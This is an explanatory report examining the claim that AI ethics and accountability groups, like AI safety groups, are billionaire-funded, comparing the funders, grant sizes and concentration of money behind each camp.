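# The counter-claim that AI ethics groups are also billionaire-funded

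## What charge is this a reply to, and who has made the reply?

"AI ethics groups are billionaire-funded too" is a reply to a charge about who funds warnings of an AI catastrophe. The charge is roughly that a few very rich people, most of them close to a movement called effective altruism, pay for the organizations that give these warnings, and that their money steers both the research and the law. People who make the reply point to the critics' own funders. Groups that work on biased algorithms or workplace surveillance take grants from the Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up, and from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, whose money comes from much older fortunes.

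AI safety groups, the target of the charge, work mainly on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Much of this work is technical, such as studying what happens inside a model, testing it for dangerous abilities, or attacking it to see how it fails. *Closing the Gap*, Brad Leclerc's essay comparing the two camps, lists nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR among the main safety institutions, along with the internal safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are paid by companies that build the systems.

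AI ethics and accountability groups work mainly on harms that AI already causes, including bias, surveillance, poor labour conditions and the growing power of a few corporations. Well-known examples are the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR). These groups and AI safety groups generally want regulation, but the two camps seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two largely parallel tracks of research, and Leclerc reports from its network analysis that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within a single camp.

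Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The standard example of a good donation is bed nets against malaria. Many adherents later came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and many went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The movement's dominant grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

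### The charge, from 2022 to 2026

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after co-writing a paper on the dangers of large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots, and launched DAIR in 2021. Her essay of 30 November 2022, Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), appeared just after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, until then one of the movement's largest donors. (A court later convicted him of fraud.)

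Gebru argues that money given for "safe" AI paid for harmful products. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other wealthy backers committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 so that it would build AI to benefit everyone. OpenAI then released GPT-3, which set off a race to build ever larger models, and those models produced hateful text and disinformation in bulk. "Research priorities follow the funding," Gebru writes. Her essay shows who paid more clearly than it shows what the money changed. Its most concrete sign of influence on researchers is a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards and sponsorship by Bankman-Fried's charity. Gebru had never seen such a sum in any discipline. But the essay gives no example of a researcher who dropped a question or changed a finding to please a donor.

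Less than a year later, the charge reached Washington. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that Coefficient Giving was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the funder had in effect created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A 1970 act allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would turn to existential dangers and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict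 of interest.

The funder's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees in AI policy do not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon found slight evidence against this in an August 2022 document, in which the funder said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The funder also asked for ideological diversity in the same document, so it is weak evidence of a loyalty test. The fellows' involvement in AI policy also varied. One joined the staff of a senator involved in AI licensing straight after a job at OpenAI, while another had limited involvement in AI policy, according to the senator's office.

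By the autumn of 2025, the charge had supporters on the right. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, posted that effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI through what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Eva Roytburg (2025) covered the posts for Fortune in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who traces more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors. He cited a poll as evidence of that money's effect, in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

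That is thin evidence, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Fortune's Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If donors bought a propaganda campaign, the public doesn't seem to have adopted its message. The funder said that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits.

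Gebru and Sacks make much the same accusation about money, though they want nearly opposite things. Gebru objects that companies rush out harmful models in the name of safety, while Sacks has long pushed for an industry free of regulation.

In September 2026 the rest of the administration joined in. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology dangerous. These attacks target the ideology more than its funding. Nolan and Forlini read them as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before Congress can act on it.

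The left still makes its own version of the charge. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025 went to "long-term and existential risk", against about $150 million for global health and development. Davis thinks this money mostly circulates among effective altruists, through fellowships, conferences and think tanks. He also says the $490 million went "overwhelmingly" to AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with Leclerc's report that the funder's AI safety grants for that year were on track to pass $130 million. Either the two are counting different things or one of them is wrong.

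### Four claims in one phrase

"Billionaire-funded" covers at least four separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

Hardly anyone disputes that the money comes from billionaires. Gebru names seven rich men, including Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Bordelon put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion. Leclerc puts Tallinn's at around $900 million, so he may not be a billionaire.

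A further claim is that only a few donors supply the money. This matters more for control, because a hundred billionaires with different opinions could not steer a field in one direction. According to Fortune, Weiss-Blatt's circle of donors consists of Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, is an example of dependence on a single donor. It received $55 million from Coefficient Giving before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, and Bordelon describes the funder as almost its only source of money. The center insists that it alone chooses its research projects. Adelstein calls the wider landscape "more fragmented and less sinister" than the critics make out, and Weiss-Blatt's own map shows hundreds of separate entities. But those entities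 could still share the same four donors, so their number does little to settle whether control is concentrated.

Then there is the claim that the donors profit from AI. Here Bordelon has the most detail:

- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. A year later Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million.
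- Luke Muehlhauser, one of the funder's senior program officers, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine said that the OpenAI grant bought no equity and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. These replies address the suspicion of personal greed fairly well, but they do less to address the problem that a philanthropy of this kind has more to give away when Anthropic does well. People who work in AI safety now raise this point themselves. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI" and asks what a crash would do to the field's budget. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*,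 argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and wants humanists to take over the lead.

Even where donors have a financial stake in AI, it is not obvious which policies would serve it. In 2023 the dispute was over licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI. Raji thought licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the costs would fall on those companies and not on start-ups, a claim many experts dispute. Anthropic would supposedly benefit from licensing, but one of its co-founders, Jack Clark, had already opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

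The last claim is that the money buys political access. The main evidence is the Horizon fellows, but Bordelon also cites think tanks. RAND, a research organization that much of Washington relies on, received $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, another billionaire's policy group, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. RAND answered that its rules keep any funder from influencing its analysis. The access was real, but its effect on any bill can only be inferred.

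### Who has made the reply

The reply seems to have no well-known first statement and no author who claims it. People use it informally as a retort, and only related arguments appear in writing, each sharing part of it.

Near the end of the Politico report, Raji says that the money and coordination behind Coefficient Giving's network far exceed those of a loose alliance of civil society groups, including the Algorithmic Justice League. A reader who wanted to counter this could have looked up that group's donors. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* reports at least $1.9 million for the group from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and others, and $3.7 million in initial funding for Gebru's DAIR from a similar list of donors.

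Levine and Zwetsloot made a milder comparison. Both told Bordelon that other organizations also pay for technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Neither organization is an AI ethics group, and this appeal to common practice doesn't depend on how ethics groups are funded. When effective altruists discussed the report online, one commenter argued similarly, with a "70% hunch" that Horizon would not look unusually risky beside other corporate and foundation partnerships on Capitol Hill. The same commenter thought the conflict-of-interest question was reasonable and asked for someone to check the hunch.

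Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, by another defender of AI safety, answers Raji and her fellow critic Suresh Venkatasubramanian by pointing to the technology companies instead. The author, who belongs to the safety community, counted thirty AI lobbyists at Meta alone, and safety groups' spending looked small next to the industry's. The author wanted the ethics camp as an ally against those companies, so a list of that camp's rich donors would have been out of place. Adelstein does not compare donors in his answer to Sacks either. He told Fortune that if some wealthy people agree a risk is serious, this "isn't an argument against it".

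Johnston (2026) comes closest to the reply's wording in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic: "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." The accusers here, though, are industry figures and their political allies. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety groups, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked after 8 September 2026, when a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation in a thread that went viral. Many of the posts came from accounts with ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future. This method can identify the heaviest posters and their ties, but it can't establish that anyone paid for or directed the posts, and Johnston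 also found heavy posters with no known industry ties. Johnston concedes much of the original accusation, agreeing that safety groups are well funded and that powerful interest groups deserve scepticism.

Conservative outlets have also cited the ethics side's donors, but to attack the groups and their funders. BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026) used Omidyar funding to criticize a Guardian series about AI and work, which the newspaper says is editorially independent of its funders. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* cited the Collective Intelligence Project's Omidyar and Ford funding as a sign of left-wing bias.

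Leclerc comes closest to making this reply in substance. He compares the two funding systems, "Tech wealth on one side, progressive philanthropy on the other", and argues that each camp's favourite criticism of the other is also a pitch to its own funders. An ethics researcher who calls existential risk a distraction is also telling MacArthur why ethics work deserves the next grant, and a safety researcher who calls ethics work technically unserious is making the same kind of pitch to Coefficient Giving. Leclerc believes that most of these researchers mean what they say, and that the funding rewards them for saying it. He blames both systems for keeping the camps apart and does not use the comparison to excuse the safety side. He also thinks the two systems' money differs in kind as well as in amount.

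## Who pays for AI ethics and accountability organizations?

Almost all the traced funding for AI ethics and accountability groups comes from foundations. It matters a good deal whether a foundation's donor is still alive, because a living donor can redirect the money or cut it off, as Pierre Omidyar can with the Omidyar Network and Moskovitz and Tuna can with Coefficient Giving. An endowed foundation invests a past gift, gives away part of the returns, and is governed by a board. The Ford Foundation, for example, has a $16 billion endowment, and the income from it doesn't depend on any billionaire's approval of Ford's grants. Granted AI's *Ford Foundation*, an aggregator's profile, lists $825.7 million of investment income.

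The grants are hard to trace because small groups often have no legal status of their own and take money through a larger charity, called a fiscal sponsor. Ford's grants for the Algorithmic Justice League went to four recipients with other names between 2020 and 2025. Secondary databases also get the amounts wrong. InfluenceWatch's *Code for Science and Society*, from the conservative Capital Research Center, lists MacArthur Foundation grants of $1.25 million for DAIR and $500,000 for the League in 2023. The foundation's own list, also titled *Code for Science and Society*, shows $450,000 and $250,000 for that year.

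### Four groups and their funders

The AI Now Institute grew out of a 2016 symposium, to which MacArthur gave $25,000. MacArthur Foundation's *New York University*, a list of grants to the university that then housed the institute, shows $1.5 million in general support from 2017, over a little more than four years. Luminate, Omidyar's other grantmaker, gave $1.5 million in the same year. (Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* has two identical entries for this grant, so the true figure may be $3 million, or one entry may be a duplicate.) Ford has given smaller sums more often, with grants of $250,000 in 2019, $170,000 in 2022, $575,000 in 2023 (after an increase), and $367,500 in November 2025.

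The AI Now Institute now takes money only from foundations and shows their logos on its website. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute* lists the supporters shown there in June 2024 as Open Society, Ford, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. Past supporters included the MacArthur, Sloan and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, as well as two living billionaires' organizations, Melinda French Gates's Pivotal Ventures and Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation. Microsoft Research and DeepMind were also past supporters, so AI Now has at some point had money from all three sources that the label "billionaire-funded" conflates: living donors, old endowments and the AI industry.

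MacArthur has since resumed funding AI Now. MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration* lists $300,000 for AI Now in 2025, and the foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced $2 million more in February 2026, for work on national security. The $2 million grant is the largest single grant to AI Now with a published amount.

The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the five funders behind DAIR's $3.7 million launch in December 2021, have since given it another $3.6 million. Ford gave $1.1 million in 2023 and $1.25 million in 2025. MacArthur gave $450,000 in 2023 and $800,000 in 2025, according to MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*.

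Gebru acknowledged that such money could do harm. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) quotes her Guardian op-ed, in which she wrote that the tech leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy. If she antagonized a potential funder, "it is not only my job on the line", because her colleagues would suffer too. For this reason, DAIR planned to earn more of its income from consulting. Gebru raised this concern about her own institute a year before she raised much the same one in her Wired essay on effective altruism.

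The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from facial recognition and other algorithms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in July 2023 that the group had received at least $1.9 million from funders including the Ford, Sloan and Mozilla foundations. Ford probably gave about a third of that, since it granted $121,330 in 2020 and $570,000 in 2021. Ford approved another $1.33 million in August 2023, and the Heising-Simons Foundation gave $400,000 that year.

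Ford's October 2025 grant of $710,144 to the League may be the unspent part of its 2023 grant, transferred to a new fiscal sponsor. The October grant went to a new sponsor but has the same description as the 2023 grant, which still had months to run. Ford has therefore given the League about $2 million or, if the October grant was new money, about $2.7 million.

Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, lists its funders for each year but not how much they gave. The only funders listed for 2013, the first year, are Microsoft Research and Microsoft Corporation. Microsoft last appears in 2017, and by then most of the listed funders are foundations. Several belong to living donors, including Omidyar's two organizations, Pivotal Ventures, Craig Newmark Philanthropies (from the founder of Craigslist) and the Siegel Family Endowment (from a founder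 of the hedge fund Two Sigma). The National Science Foundation, a government agency, has also funded some of the work. In five of the years, one entry reads only "Anonymous".

The 2024 list has sixteen entries, and no funder whose grants are public looks dominant. MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* lists grants totaling $4.76 million between 2014 and 2024. The latest is $1.4 million over three years, or about $467,000 a year if MacArthur pays it evenly. Grantable's *Data & Society Research Institute Inc* puts the institute's 2024 revenue at $5.9 million, so MacArthur, one of its steadiest backers, would be covering about 8 percent of that.

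### The joint programmes

Funders have also pooled or coordinated their money, and the earliest large example best supports the counter-claim. Johnson (2017), in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*, listed what each donor gave to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. Two living billionaires supplied about three quarters of the money. One of them, Hoffman, had helped to found OpenAI just over a year earlier as one of its backers, alongside Musk and Thiel.

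Most of the fund's work centred on the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, but AI Now and Data & Society both list it as a supporter. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later reported that the fund received $26 million from 2017 to 2022 and did not name Pallotta among the donors. His $1 million would exactly account for the gap, but nobody seems to have confirmed that he didn't pay.

In November 2023 ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. They were Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor, Heising-Simons, Open Society, the Wallace Global Fund, and two founded by Pierre Omidyar, the Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund. The announcement did not give each foundation's share. It is also unclear how much of the money was new, because the foundations said the pledge built on years of investment and gave ongoing work as examples. The aims ranged from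 election security to AI for health and climate, so only part of the sum could have reached groups like AI Now.

The Omidyar Network followed in December with $30 million. Axios' *Scoop* described this as the first money released after the Harris announcement, which suggests it counts towards the $200 million. The Omidyar Network had commissioned focus groups from FGS Global, a communications consultancy, to help it decide what to fund. Participants wanted to prioritise immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property theft over existential risk, and the programme adopted those priorities. Early recipients included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, and Humane Intelligence, which audits AI systems.

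Here a living billionaire's organization clearly chose a side in the dispute between the two camps and funded it. The focus groups make the choice look less like one man's preference, but they are weak evidence of what the public wanted. Axios did not report how many people took part or what the moderators asked them. The Omidyar Network also chose the consultant and was already interested in concentrated corporate power, so the findings may only have confirmed what its staff already thought. None of this shows that the recipients changed their views to get the money, and a union institute would care about workers without a donor.

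Humanity AI, the largest programme, began on 14 October 2025, when ten foundations committed $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) described it as an attempt to reduce AI developers' control over the technology. Six of the ten had also joined the 2023 pledge: Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor and the Omidyar Network. The other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

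The $500 million is spread across several budgets. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, members make grants from their own budgets in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a separate pooled fund. MacArthur gave $2 million to AI Now, $500,000 to Data & Society and $2 million to the London School of Economics from its own budget.

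The pooled fund made its first grants on 12 May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR, and $3 million for AI Civics, a programme of public discussions in libraries that Data & Society leads. Other grants of $500,000 went to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, and the Partnership on AI, which Facebook, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google set up in 2016. The fund reserved another $10 million for an open call. The $500 million figure therefore overstates the budget of AI ethics groups, because it includes a good deal of money for schools, newsrooms and foreign policy experts.

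### DAIR's launch money, funder by funder

The word "billionaire" leaves out much about who provided DAIR's $3.7 million. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) thanked Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society. Within a week, press reports also named Rockefeller. The amounts from three of these five funders are public. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists $1 million, MacArthur's list shows the same amount, and Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) reports nearly $200,000.

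| Launch funder | Amount | Where the fortune came from | Who controls it now | Living billionaire behind it in 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $1 million | Ford Motor Company | A board of trustees | No |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1 million | John D. MacArthur's insurance and property businesses | A board of directors | No |
| Rockefeller Foundation | Nearly $200,000 | Standard Oil | A board of trustees | No |
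| Open Society Foundations | Unknown | George Soros's hedge funds | A board under his son Alexander | Yes |
| Kapor Center | Unknown | Mitch Kapor's software company, Lotus, and later investments | The Kapor family's organization, with professional staff | Probably not |

The three endowed foundations gave about $2.2 million, or 59 percent, of DAIR's launch money. Open Society and Kapor together gave the other $1.5 million, roughly. Kapor is rich but not generally considered a billionaire, so Soros, who funds Open Society, is the only clear case. His foundations gave less than about 40 percent of the launch money, since Kapor gave part of that share. InfluenceWatch reports that Open Society has given $1.25 million to DAIR's fiscal sponsor since 2021, but the sponsor hosts many other projects, and some of the money may have gone to them.

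Open Society also fits the categories badly. Soros had already transferred most of his fortune to it by 2021 and could no longer take the money back, so in that respect the foundation resembles the Ford Foundation. But he still chaired the board when DAIR opened, and his son took over in late 2022. Because the Soros family runs Open Society, it can change the foundation's priorities more easily than Henry Ford's descendants could change the Ford Foundation's, although one descendant, Henry Ford III, joined that board in 2019.

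The Omidyar Network and Luminate both spend the eBay fortune of Pierre Omidyar, who is alive and a multibillionaire. Luminate was part of the Omidyar Network until 2018, which explains why the Chronicle of Philanthropy credited Luminate with the share of the 2017 fund that the Omidyar Network had announced. A donor list that names both, such as AI Now's in 2024, has one fewer independent donor than it appears to.

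The Mozilla Foundation, which has no billionaire owner, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. Most of that company's revenue has come from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. The foundation also receives grants from other organizations, including, according to InfluenceWatch, the Omidyar Network, Luminate and Open Society. A Mozilla grant is therefore better described as indirect funding from the technology industry, along with some money from Omidyar and Soros.

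### How far "billionaire-funded" is true

Living billionaires have given money to AI Now and Data & Society, and one of them very probably helped launch DAIR. The link to billionaires is weakest for the Algorithmic Justice League. Apart from any billionaire money that reached it through Mozilla, its closest known link is the $400,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, whose co-founder Liz Simons is the daughter of the late hedge fund billionaire James Simons.

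The stronger claim, that living billionaires provide most of these groups' funding, has much less support. Ford and MacArthur alone have given the four at least $18 million since 2014. The known amounts from living-donor funders are far smaller: Luminate's $1.5 million or $3 million for AI Now, the Heising-Simons grant, and the $1.5 million or so that Open Society and Kapor gave DAIR. This comparison favours the endowed foundations, because Ford and MacArthur give a figure for every grant, while AI Now and Data & Society list the Omidyar Network and Open Society without amounts. The missing figures could matter most for AI Now, because three of its five supporters in June 2024 were Omidyar or Soros organizations.

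The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2023 that billionaires with technology fortunes mostly backed promising uses of AI, while foundations without technology money tended to fund research on its harms. Omidyar, who funded both, was a partial exception.

If Ford and Rockefeller money counts as billionaire money, nearly every group here is billionaire-funded, and so are many universities and museums. Unlike a living donor, Henry Ford can't complain to DAIR about a paper, but a Ford Foundation programme officer can, so Gebru's fear of antagonizing a funder applies to foundation grants too.

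## How do the two pools of money compare in size and concentration?

AI safety groups draw on a much larger pool of philanthropy than AI ethics and accountability groups do, and one funder supplied most of it in 2025. The exact ratio is unknown because the totals for the two sides count different things.

### The safety side

The best figures come from Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

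In a hiring notice that closed in May, Coefficient Giving said it expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. By September it expected to give at least that much to AI alone, and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. Some of these commitments run for years. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The yearly totals therefore show what the funder promised in a year, which may differ from what it paid out.

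These figures mostly resolve the conflict between Davis and Leclerc over 2025. The $490 million that Davis counted in Jacobin covers all "long-term and existential risk", including preparation for pandemics. The funder's own AI figure is about 72 percent of that, so "overwhelmingly" slightly overstated AI's share. Leclerc's figure of $130 million is much too low for the full year, unless he counted only part of the portfolio.

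Large-scale funding for AI safety is recent. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the whole field's spending at about $9 million in 2017, and Coefficient Giving alone gave roughly $46 million in 2023. Such older estimates exclude work on fairness, privacy and disinformation by design, so they don't measure the size of the ethics side.

The other large safety funders are far smaller, though some are growing fast. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million went to AI. Most of the other figures below are rough estimates from the funders' public statements.

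| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Several wealthy donors whom it advises | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | About $30 million | About $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | About $29 million | $20–40 million |
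| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | About $10 million | About $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | About $250 million |

The figures in the 2026 column are especially uncertain. The Longview figure doubles Longview's growth in the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at the AI safety share of a $1 billion plan that also covers medicine and other causes. Some money may also be counted twice, since these funders sometimes give through one another.

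Funding may soon far exceed the 2026 figures. Anthropic has gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies listed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

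Treating that $40 billion as AI safety money would be a mistake, because Coefficient Giving itself gives heavily to other causes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that the funder has committed $4.5 billion over three years to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. The 2026 portion is $1 billion, about as much as the funder planned to spend on AI.

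### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

In 2025, Sacks relied on a total of more than $1 billion from Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research. Fortune (2025) reported that she had identified Coefficient Giving as by far the largest donor. In October 2026, she published a new map totaling $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for $2.034 billion of that, or about 71 percent.

The new total is not a sum that anyone has spent. It adds together past grants, capital transfers, recommendations and projected commitments:

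- A past grant is money that a funder has awarded, though the recipient may not have spent it all.
- A capital transfer gives an organization money that it may hold for years. In 2021, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, received cryptocurrency then worth $665 million.
- A recommendation is advice to a donor, who can ignore it. If the donor follows it, and the resulting grant is also on the map, the same dollar can count twice.
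- A projected commitment is a plan, and plans change.

Adding these up makes some sense as a measure of the money backing the safety movement, but much less as a measure of what the movement has already spent.

Coefficient Giving's $2.034 billion share appears to depend heavily on projected spending. Its AI safety grants since 2017 totaled about $336 million by one earlier count, which excluded the 2024 and 2025 commitments. Adding those two years brings the total to roughly $850 million. The definitions don't match exactly, but reaching $2.034 billion would be hard without including all of the $1 billion planned for 2026 and some other money.

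The New York Post reported an even larger figure from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, which claims that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post about that coverage, calls it deceptive. The $5.9 billion is twice Weiss-Blatt's total, even though hers includes money not yet spent. But the Bull Moose report counts only about $611 million in donations to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations. Most of the $5.9 billion presumably went elsewhere, probably to malaria nets and other health programmes.

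### Why one total can't be divided by the other

The closest figure to a total for the ethics side is Humanity AI's $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. That money pays for education, art and labour projects as well as accountability work. Weiss-Blatt's total is almost six times the $500 million, and Coefficient Giving's 2026 plan is at least ten times the yearly average.

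Neither ratio means much. Weiss-Blatt's map mixes years of past grants with future plans, while Humanity AI's pledge starts in October 2025 and leaves out both its members' earlier grants and money from funders outside the coalition, such as Open Society and Luminate. Weiss-Blatt was trying to trace as much of the safety movement's money as she could, while the foundations were announcing a joint programme.

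Grants to individual organizations allow a fairer comparison. Ford and MacArthur have given AI Now, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society at least $18 million in total since 2014. The largest published grant to AI Now is $2 million. The latest grant recommended for Redwood is nearly four times that $18 million total, to be spent over two years. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That grant exceeds Humanity AI's average yearly budget for all its causes.

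Part of this gap exists because technical safety work costs more. Technical safety groups buy a lot of computing power and compete with AI companies for staff, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more money for both. A group that studies workplace surveillance doesn't need a cluster of AI chips. The gap in the number of researchers is therefore probably smaller than the gap in dollars, but costs alone can hardly explain a difference this large.

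### Concentration

Coefficient Giving supplied about 73 percent of the 2025 money in the table above. Based on expected figures for 2026, its share would fall to about 57 percent, mainly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The field would then depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it would also receive more money tied to the AI industry, since the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from an AI company.

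Coefficient Giving's share of the money probably understates its influence. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff describe advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Coefficient Giving also helps create organizations it thinks should exist. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up funding and lets a few people's judgement affect a large part of the field. Groups that Coefficient Giving turns down can still go to other donors, but some of those donors may be taking its advice.

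Safety groups can survive without its support, at least on a small scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest, raised $1.8 million from individual supporters in its 2025 fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund brought the total to $3.4 million. This was the best result in MIRI's history, but it was 56 percent of the goal and roughly a tenth of what Redwood can now expect each year.

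FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, looks more diversified, though its main funders are not all independent. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. Bordelon described the Georgetown center as almost entirely dependent on Coefficient Giving, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund.

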